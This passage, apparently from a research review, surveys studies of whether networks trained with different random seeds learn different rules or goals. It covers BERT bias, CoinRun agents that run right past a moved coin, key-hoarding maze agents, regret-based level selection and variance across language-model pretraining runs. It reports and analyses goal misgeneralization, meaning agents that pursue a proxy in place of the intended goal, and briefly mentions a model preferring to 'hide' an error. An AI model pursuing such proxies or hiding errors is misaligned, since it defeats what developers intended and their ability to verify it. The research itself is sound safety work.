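Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by pretraining each of the 25 models for a further 50,000 steps on text in which a program had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, the range moved to between 0.0 and 0.4, and accuracy hardly changed. Pretraining from scratch on such text gave an average of 0.19, which was not clearly better than the extra 50,000 steps. A developer might also have found a model with low bias by trying different seeds, but this would have taken many pretraining runs, and the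 low bias might not have carried over to other sentences.

### Why a rule is weaker evidence than a goal

Two runs that sort sentences by different rules do not necessarily have different goals, because the test given earlier also requires both runs to be competent. A BERT that labels "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor" may be unable to track who did what to whom. In that case it is failing at the intended task, like the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when its view was upside down. The passive sentences may be an example, because none of the hundred runs could handle them.

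A classifier's behaviour also gives an observer little evidence of a goal. It produces one answer per input, and the answer does not affect what it sees next. The shield-gathering agent could go around an obstacle or change its route, so an observer could recognise its aim from the different actions that served it. An observer could describe two classifier runs equally well as having different rules or as using different methods to do the same job.

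The BERT results show that models with equal test scores can follow different rules when the training data fit both rules. Whether the same holds for goals depends partly on how often a wrong goal would cause errors during training. An agent's goal affects nearly everything it does, so training may have many more chances to correct a wrong goal than a mistake about an unusual sentence, unless the wrong goal produces the same behaviour as the intended one throughout training.

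### How the training data decide whether seeds agree

Small networks trained from scratch on artificial grammar avoid part of the problem about ability, because different runs of the same architecture can learn either of two rules perfectly. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained such networks to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" A network could also learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different questions only when another auxiliary precedes the main one. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

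Qin and colleagues kept every sentence of this revealing kind out of the question training. They also gave most of the networks a second task, repeating statements, and varied the statements. In some, a clause interrupts the main sentence, as "who doesn't sing" does above, and in others the clause comes at the end. The repetition task contains no information about how to form a question, but it largely determined which rule the networks used.

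They trained 50 seeds on each set of data, and every run answered all the ordinary test questions correctly. When none of the repeated sentences were interrupted, none of the 50 learned the correct rule. When all of them were interrupted, the runs strongly favoured it. When only some were interrupted, different seeds could learn different rules. For example, when 10 percent of the repeated sentences had their extra clause at the end, the runs that stabilised had scores clustered around either 100 or 0 percent on the revealing sentences.

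Many runs on mixed data did not settle down. To measure this, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the change in accuracy from one test to the next:

instability = average of |accuracy(t) − accuracy(t−1)|

An unstable run's answers on the revealing sentences could swing back and forth while its score on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. The finished model's behaviour then depends on both the seed and when the developer stops training. Every stable run in the mixing experiment consistently followed one of the rules.

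The variety of sentence structures also mattered. In one set of experiments, all the repeated sentences were interrupted, but the number of distinct grammatical structures varied. With fewer than five, the networks applied the correct rule to structures they had seen but could not extend it to new ones. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably applied the correct rule to both seen and new structures. But when 99 percent of the repeated sentences had their extra clause at the end, greater variety in the remaining 1 percent made the runs commit to the wrong rule.

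The cross-run correlation is therefore high when the data strongly favour one rule, even for a developer who does not know which rule it is. The seed determines which rule a run learns only when the data mixture is near the balance point, and the developer would have to find that point without knowing in advance which sentences reveal the difference. Qin and colleagues used small networks and artificial data, and they caution that the findings may not carry over to larger networks.

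The architecture and training settings can also affect how many runs learn one rule rather than another. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to recognise strings of brackets such as "(())". Two rules gave the right answer on every training example: checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets, and checking that the brackets were properly nested. The rules give different answers for a string like "())(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. All the networks scored at least 99 percent on ordinary strings, but on strings where the rules disagree, most fell into distinct groups, one for each rule.

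Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer ones towards counting. This complicates the argument that all runs will find the simplest rule, since the simplest rule seems to depend on the network. On the revealing strings, the output of some one-layer networks trained without weight decay depended only on the first bracket. This crude rule may have survived from early in training, and it could not be detected from ordinary strings.

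Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network had learned by looking at which brackets it attended to in ordinary strings, without using strings on which the two rules give different answers. This would help a developer who does not know where two rules will disagree. It worked here because the researchers knew both candidate rules and what traces nesting might leave in the network.

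The random seed can also affect whether a network generalises at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers than they had seen. At many network sizes, networks trained from different seeds fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trains only one network of each size might therefore see a sudden jump in ability and attribute it to size when it was due to the seed.

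Fine-tuning a much larger model shows a similar contrast between what training determines and what varies by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model with 35 billion weights to write out its reasoning in Greek. Across three seeds, its accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that was tested. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Three seeds is a small sample, but the steady length is better evidence than the constant use of Greek that training had fixed how the model reasoned, because a behaviour already at 100 percent has little room to vary.

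## CoinRun: agents that learn to go right instead of fetching the coin

An agent that acts over many steps shows its aim more clearly than a classifier does, and developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. In a video game, the network receives the screen as an image at each step and outputs a probability for every available action. The training code draws an action from those probabilities, the game moves on, and the agent receives a reward, which is often zero. After a stretch of play, the code adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. Training tries to maximise the average *return*:

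return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, ten points that arrive after 100 steps count as about nine. The agent receives images and rewards, but no description of what the rewards are for.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Each run lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and took about 30 hours on one graphics chip.

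On all of those levels, going right and fetching the coin earn the same points. The researchers separated the two aims by moving the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues plot how often the trained agents missed the coin and compare this with how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Such an agent would still sometimes bump into the coin on its way. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline. Either most agents were slightly drawn to the coin, or the agents from a few seeds had learned to fetch it and the rest had not.

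The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents separately, on levels where the coin was usually in its normal place. They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following a fixed rule that reacts only to the neighbouring cell. For artificial paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent had a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it gave 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence of a goal is the agents' visible skill in reaching the end.

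### What an average over seeds leaves open

The conference version of the paper reports consistent behaviour across ten random seeds, while a later version gives the number only as "multiple". Neither gives results for each seed. If "consistent" means that all ten agents ran for the end of the level, as many as 26 percent of all seeds could still produce agents that fetch the coin. If a hundred seeds had all given that result, the figure would be 3 percent.

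The plotted failure rates do not give the fraction of seeds that adopted the proxy. Suppose agents fetch the moved coin on 50 percent of levels, averaged over all seeds and levels. At least three very different populations would produce that number:

| Population | Average | Chance that one seed makes the same choice on two levels | Chance that two seeds make the same choice on one level |
|---|---|---|---|
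| Half the seeds always fetch the coin and half never do | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Every seed fetches it at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every seed fetches it on the same half of the levels, such as those where it lies near the route | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Agents from different seeds have different goals only in the top row. In the middle row the agents are indifferent, and in the bottom row they all follow one rule and fail together. Comparing two seeds on a single level would not distinguish the top row from the middle one, so a researcher has to follow each seed over many levels.

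An average near 0 or 100 percent is more informative. If agents ignored the coin on an average of 95 percent of levels, at most 5 percent of the seeds could have produced agents that reliably fetch it.

### Moving the coin in training

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. A share of 2 percent, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin at test, and larger shares, up to 20 percent, reduced it further.

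This is a large effect for a small incentive. An agent that missed the coin on all of those levels would lose only about 0.2 points out of 10 on average. But when the coin never moves, an agent that goes right loses nothing, so there is no reward signal to correct it.

Training levels have to vary in a way that separates getting the coin from going right. The 100,000 original levels differed in their layouts and enemies, which made the agents skilful without teaching them to look for the coin. In a related maze game, the researchers trained agents to guide a mouse to cheese in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. In further experiments, the researchers placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

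Changing the choice of levels also takes a developer much less computing than adding runs. Training ten more seeds of the original CoinRun recipe would take about 300 hours of computing and would probably yield mostly agents that run past the coin.

### Keys and chests

In another game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

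At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The detours delayed its reward and so lowered its return. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were shown in the on-screen inventory.

Collecting keys is a step towards the intended goal, and the agent seems to have learned to value that step for itself, much as Shah and colleagues' agent did with shields. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. The proxy did not match the reward perfectly even in training, since an agent that collects keys too eagerly loses a little time in an ordinary maze, but that loss was evidently too small to correct the behaviour.

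### Two proxies in one agent

The training method gives each agent two parts. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts how much reward will follow from the current screen. Training uses that prediction to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Both parts use the same image-processing layers.

To learn what the critic responds to, Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

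"Go right" and "go to the end wall" had explained the agent's behaviour equally well because the agent could not get past the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor aiming for the wall would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

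The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so the agent does not have two competing goals. But the actor and critic generalised differently even though they learned from the same play in the same run. Seeds that all ignore the coin could differ in a similar way. One might head right without limit while another stops at the wall, and nobody would notice the difference while the wall was solid, because it would block both.

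### Levels chosen by an adversary

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built simplified versions of these maze games to find out how rare the revealing levels can be before training fails. Let α be the share of training levels that are revealing, meaning that the goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and scale the return to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each revealing one, so its average return is at most α below the best agent's. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training can return an agent with the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how often this will happen, which depends on what the network learns easily.

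With ordinary training, agents in a keys-and-chests game and in a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner kept pursuing the proxy until about 10 percent of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In a third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares there. Longer training helped a little in the dish game, but when distinguishing levels were very rare, even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the problem.

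Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the levels by *regret*:

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return on it

An agent that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else. A program that looks for high-regret levels, called an adversary, will therefore keep presenting those levels until the agent changes. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels, whatever the proxy is.

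The adversary keeps a store of about 4,000 levels and replaces those with low estimated regret. In a more advanced version, it also makes edited copies of the levels it keeps. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels were revealing. The best version worked in all three games at every non-zero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it could calculate the best possible return on each level exactly, which developers normally can't do.

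Without that advantage, the advanced version did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. It estimated the best possible return from the agent's best result so far. On levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret and selected the wrong levels. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the unusual levels and some way of producing those levels. When the original levels included none, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese.

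These experiments used eight seeds for the corner game, three for the dish game and five for keys and chests. The main results are again averages, this time with standard errors, which show how much the seeds vary but not whether they fall into groups. For example, eight seeds with an average score of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.1 could be two groups of four, scoring about 0.24 and 0.76, or they could be spread evenly between about 0.1 and 0.9. This matters most near the threshold, where average scores are intermediate. Seeds might well divide there, as they did in Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments when the data were near the balance point between two rules.

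Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped the behaviour of one corner-game agent from each training set-up by moving the cheese around a fixed maze. Some agents had blind spots, places where they failed to collect the cheese. Each map covers only the first of the eight seeds, so the maps do not show whether other seeds had the same blind spots.

### When the proxy is easier to learn

The CoinRun results suggest that runs with different seeds tend to learn the same wrong goal when it is much easier to learn than the intended one and training does not penalise it. The dish game is more direct evidence that ease of learning matters, because the researchers could adjust that ease. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about without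 changing the task or the reward.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for each object, agents trained in the ordinary way were somewhat resistant to learning the proxy goal, even when levels that distinguished it from the intended goal were very rare. Adding more grids for the dish made agents much more likely to go for the dish instead of the cheese.

With one grid each, and with cheese and dish always together in training, nothing in the recipe would favour either object, so agents should choose each about equally often over many seeds. Half the seeds might produce agents that prefer cheese and half agents that prefer the dish, or every seed might produce an agent with no preference. An average score would not distinguish these cases.

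A larger study of maze agents also suggests that the training recipe shapes an agent's goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, many of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. Although training had not required consistent preferences, a simple ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted which one it chose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

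The preferences depended on which features stood out to the network, and those learned in the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young predicted the preferences from each agent's training history, using a model with only 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Large random differences between runs would have made such predictions difficult. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not directly measure how much the seed matters.

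The seed may matter more when two cues are about equally easy to learn. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that agents' preferences could change when only the seed changed.

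## A thousand retrained maze agents

The clearest evidence that the seed alone can change what a competent agent pursues comes from a 2023 study of game-playing agents that are tiny by current standards. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They reported results for each agent separately, which was not done in the CoinRun experiments.

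### A line, a gem and a flaw in the first test

Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to reproduce a result of Langosco and colleagues, who had trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. In the test, a red line and a yellow gem replaced the yellow line. An agent that had learned to seek the line's shape would go to the red line, and one that had learned to seek its colour would go to the gem. In 102 trials, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, not counting mazes where the red line was on the way to the gem.

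Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the line was often missing from the agent's input. The game draws each image at 512 × 512 pixels, and the code shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20 percent. The original red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

They therefore built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with objects in pure colours that stay visible after shrinking. It has no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The simpler maze also cut each training run from 40 hours on a graphics chip to about 40 minutes, so training a hundred agents takes about 67 hours instead of 4,000.

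### Measuring preference and capability separately

In each test, every agent played the same 1,000 mazes, none of which it had seen in training. Its preference score was the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first. Its capability score was its average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, and one that moves at random takes about 96.

The preference score can mislead on its own. An agent that wanders at random will reach each object first about half the time, and so will a skilled agent that goes to whichever object is nearer. Episode length distinguishes these two agents, but it doesn't show which object a skilled agent prefers. An agent can be said to have a goal only if its episodes are short and its preference score is lopsided.

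An agent with a full preference for one object scores about 80 percent, not 100, because it sometimes steps on the other object by accident. The researchers measured how often this happens by putting an invisible object in the maze with a yellow line. An agent heading for the line hit the invisible object about 20 percent of the time. With 1,000 mazes per test, the standard error of a preference score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the test mazes cannot explain a large difference between two agents.

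### The same hundred agents in three tests

The researchers trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the seed, which determined both the agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. The researchers then tested each agent with a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

- *Red line.* Most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but were just as capable.
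- *Green line.* Many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most of them stayed capable.
- *Blue line.* The agents preferred the gem, and some of them lost capability.

The difference is clearest in two agents from the green-line test, which the researchers call Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 after their seeds. Both were fully capable, but Agent-3016 went for the green line and Agent-3472 went for the gem. By the behavioural test given earlier, they have different goals.

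Someone who had run only the red-line test would have concluded that the seeds mostly agreed. Testing the same agents with a green line revealed their disagreement.

### Which colour channel the agent uses

Why would a green line appeal to agents that had mostly ignored a red one? The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can find a yellow line by using only one of these grids, or channels, and nothing in the reward favours one over another. On a black background, the objects appear in the channels like this:

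| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the target in training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

Suppose an agent has learned to rely on the green channel. If it must choose between a red line and a yellow gem, only the gem shows up in that channel, so the agent goes to it. If the line is green, both objects show up there, and the line looks exactly as the target did in training. A green line doesn't show up in the red channel, so an agent that relies on that channel goes to the gem. The first agent seems to choose by shape and the second by colour, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the main difference is the channel each one happened to learn from.

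They suspected that the red and green tests had given different results because the colours of the maze's background textures are spread unevenly over the channels. So they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The red-line and green-line results were now much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference and had probably learned from both channels. Changing the backgrounds, which have nothing to do with the reward, had changed how the seeds divided.

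The channel explanation is incomplete. If it fully explained the agents' preferences, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but across the 100 agents, the first choice accounted for only 56 percent of the variance in the second. Agent-8894, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned the shape as well as a colour.

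The behaviour of another hundred agents is harder to explain. They learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one colour channel, so the researchers expected all the agents to generalise in the same way. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly. Both objects show up in the red channel, and the researchers say they do not know what caused the split.

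These agents may differ in what they notice rather than in what they pursue, since an agent that overlooks a red line has not rejected it. A developer who wanted lines and got an agent that skilfully fetches gems has a problem either way. But this possibility makes most of the maze results a poor model of a system that recognises two options and picks one. The split among the agents trained on a red line is better evidence on this point, because both objects were visible in the only channel those agents could have learned from.

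Whether colour or shape has more influence on an agent's choices also seems to depend on the recipe. Brown and Young, who used a different network and other objects, found that shape guided their maze agents more strongly than colour did. They used only one seed per agent, but argue that their many combinations of training targets partly make up for this.

### Ten unusual agents among 512

For the largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White shows up in all three channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, which gave 22 scores per agent, and then searched the scores for outliers. About ten agents stood out:

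- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. It also strongly preferred purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference at all and was highly capable in every test.
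- Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two white lines.

Some of these are failures of capability, such as Agent-9510's trouble with two targets. Agent-439 is a better candidate for having a rare goal. It might rely on the blue channel, where a yellow line is invisible, but the researchers did not work out how it recognises its target.

The researchers also picked out Agent-439 after looking at the data. With 22 scores for each of 512 agents, some agent was bound to be the most extreme on something, so "one in 512" is not a rate they set out to measure. It is safer to say that about 2 percent of seeds produced an agent that was unusual in some way these 11 tests happened to detect.

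### How many runs it takes to see a goal

If a fraction p of seeds produce a given goal, the probability that none of n independent runs produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a goal that 20 percent of seeds produce, the probability that it appears in none of three runs is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

| Share of seeds that adopt the goal | Probability that three runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
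|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 99% | 1,533 |

The last row uses 1 in 512 as the true rate, but an estimate from a single case is very rough. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.005 percent to 1.1 percent, or from one seed in 20,000 to one in 90. Across that range, a 95 percent chance of getting another agent like Agent-439 could require anywhere from about 270 to 60,000 more runs.

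The same arithmetic applies to larger models, as in a study that measured competence rather than goals. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned nine language models, the largest with about 15 billion weights, to detect made-up answers to questions. They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times, with a new seed that also determined which examples the run drew from a pool, and counted the runs with accuracy below 70 percent.

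One recipe averaged 88 percent accuracy over 59 runs. Most of the runs scored about 97 percent, but 12 fell below 70, some close to chance. Three runs picked at random from this recipe would all have passed about half the time. Of the 27 recipes with a passing average, 15 failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

Choi and colleagues also calculate what a developer can conclude when every run turns out well. After five clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 37 percent, at 90 percent confidence. It takes 22 clean runs to be 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 10 percent, and 459 to be 99 percent sure that it is at most 1 percent. These figures assume that the test detects every failure, which is fair when someone has labelled the right answers. But the red-line test shows how easily a test can miss a difference in goals.

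A failure rate also applies only to the recipe it was measured on. A small BERT model failed in none of 59 runs when trained on questions and answers, but it failed in 20 of 29 when the researchers trained it on dialogues with much the same settings. So a developer who retrains a small, cheap version of a model many times to learn how often a goal appears can't assume that the full-sized version has the same rate.

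### Training a large model once

Even 14 runs are too expensive for the largest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Doing each of those runs 14 times would have cost about $7 billion, more than the whole $5 billion.

A developer who trains once will most likely get a common outcome. If one seed in 512 leads to a strange goal, a single run avoids it 99.8 percent of the time. But the developer learns very little about the recipe from one good run, which at 95 percent confidence rules out only recipes that go wrong more than 95 percent of the time. This uncertainty matters when the developer retrains or relies on what others learned from a different run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a correct explanation of a model's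 behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with another seed.

New seeds also add little variety when nearly all of them produce the same goal. If one seed in 512 produces a different goal, two randomly chosen runs will have different goals only about 0.4 percent of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek question how far their results apply to large models. Real images rarely contain pure colours that vanish from a channel, so the effect may be peculiar to toy problems. Their maze may also be too simple for an agent to learn a meaningful general rule, and they expect more complex agents that work from images to develop a real preference between colour and shape. One of them agreed with a reviewer that the paper could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant". They still think rare, seed-dependent behaviour could exist in large models, and they cite the varying gender bias across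 25 BERT pretraining runs as a hint. However, they consider it infeasible to repeat their experiment on leading models.

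## Language models pretrained more than once on the same data

Researchers could retrain maze agents hundreds of times because each run took little compute. Pretraining a language model takes far more, so few have been pretrained more than once, and most of those are small. The models in this section are base models that learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, as the models behind chat assistants do. BERT, which Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 times, learns to fill in blanks instead.

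### Fifty pretraining runs

Pythia is a family of open language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, built for research on how training unfolds. The original family had only one run of each model because, according to *Pythia* (2023), 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), making ten runs per size and fifty in all. Each seed gave the model different initial weights and a different arrangement of the same 300 billion tokens of English text.

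Within each size, nearly all the runs scored about the same on multiple-choice tests. Since two models can reach the same score by getting different questions right, the researchers also compared individual answers, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. On science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000. It had fallen to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it would be for random guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to 37.5 percent of the questions.

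Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak in agreement arose because all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers, so it probably does not reflect shared knowledge. The later disagreement is also hard to interpret, because kappa counts a switch between two nearly tied answers the same as a firm disagreement, and models this small often guess.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the networks' internal activity to extract linguistic information such as parts of speech, sentiment and which person a pronoun refers to. How much the probes could extract, and at what point in training, hardly depended on the seed. The researchers fitted the probes to each network separately, so these results don't rule out that two runs encode the same information in different ways.

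Measures of gender bias, the closest these tests come to measuring a disposition, varied a lot between runs. Sellam and colleagues had found large differences in gender bias between BERT runs, but van der Wal and colleagues think much of the variation in their own results comes from small, unreliable tests.

### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, had final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs whose loss jumped during training.

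To find out when the two outlier runs began to go wrong, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights in each saved snapshot with 14 statistics, such as their average size and spread. They then used a statistical model to sort the snapshots into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the normal order long before their test scores dropped.

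A statistical model fitted to runs with 31 million weights could also pick out the two bad runs at 410 million. But it needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably, so a developer who used it to stop bad runs early would save little compute. The result is also based on only two bad runs.

Both outlier runs were failures of capability, and there is no evidence that they had different goals. They complicate the idea that larger models vary less, because both occurred at the largest size. If every run had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have occurred at that size only about 4 percent of the time.

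### Four phases of agreement

A base model gives a probability for every possible next token, which contains much more information than a multiple-choice answer. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares these probabilities between runs using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. To calculate it, divide the first run's probability for each possible next token by the second run's, take the logarithm, multiply by the first run's probability, and add up the results.

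Suppose only two words can follow "She opened the": "door" and "letter". Run A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while run B gives each 0.5. The divergence of A from B is

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

It would be 0 if the runs gave identical probabilities. The order matters, since KL(B‖A) is 0.51.

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and found four phases:

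| Phase | Training steps | What the models are learning | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; every token gets about the same probability | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is, mostly regardless of context | Rises quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use the context | Falls quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Better use of the context | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models |

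The third phase is surprising because the runs moved apart while every run was still getting better at predicting text. For example, suppose a word is correct 70 percent of the time, and two runs both start by giving it a 20 percent probability. If one run later gives it 50 percent and the other 90 percent, both are closer to the truth, but they now differ by 40 percentage points.

The last phase began around the time the models became better at using earlier parts of a text. This ability is a sign of induction heads, the copying components that Neel Nanda had offered as evidence of low path dependence. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these components may also stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two changes coincide. They also warn that the gradual increase in step size at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

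The same pattern appeared when the models judged which of two sentences was grammatical. Snapshots taken partway through pretraining showed that BERT runs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but there were no early snapshots to show the first two phases.

### Larger models and rarer words

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The five runs at 410 million weights included seed 3, one of the two outliers, so that size probably looks less consistent than it normally would. The faster reconvergence in larger models supports the statistical argument that larger models vary less, but only up to 410 million weights. The answers to science questions did not become more alike in the same period, as kappa stayed near 0.5.

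Agreement also depended heavily on the word the models had to predict. Runs came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", "of" and "would", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they began. Even at 410 million weights, they ended no closer on nouns than they began. The starting point is a demanding standard, though, because untrained models agree simply by treating all tokens nearly alike.

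Average agreement across all words is a poor way to compare the goals of different runs, because easy words raise it. In "I will ___ the error", every run will put "the" in the right place, but the relevant difference is whether the model prefers "report" or "hide" in the blank.

### Runs with billions of weights

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Each run took 50,000 steps, or about 60 hours on 256 specialised chips, for a total of about 153,000 chip-hours across the ten runs.

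Fixing the data order may have made little difference. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a model with 300 million weights for each source of randomness. The final loss varied almost as much when only one source varied as when both did. Its standard deviation was 0.0076 with only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 with only the data order varied, and 0.0082 with both varied.

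The table gives some of the scores from the 7-billion-weight runs. For comparison, the last column gives the standard deviation one would expect if a run had the same chance of getting each question right, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an average score p on n questions.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Expected if all questions were equally hard (points) |
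|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
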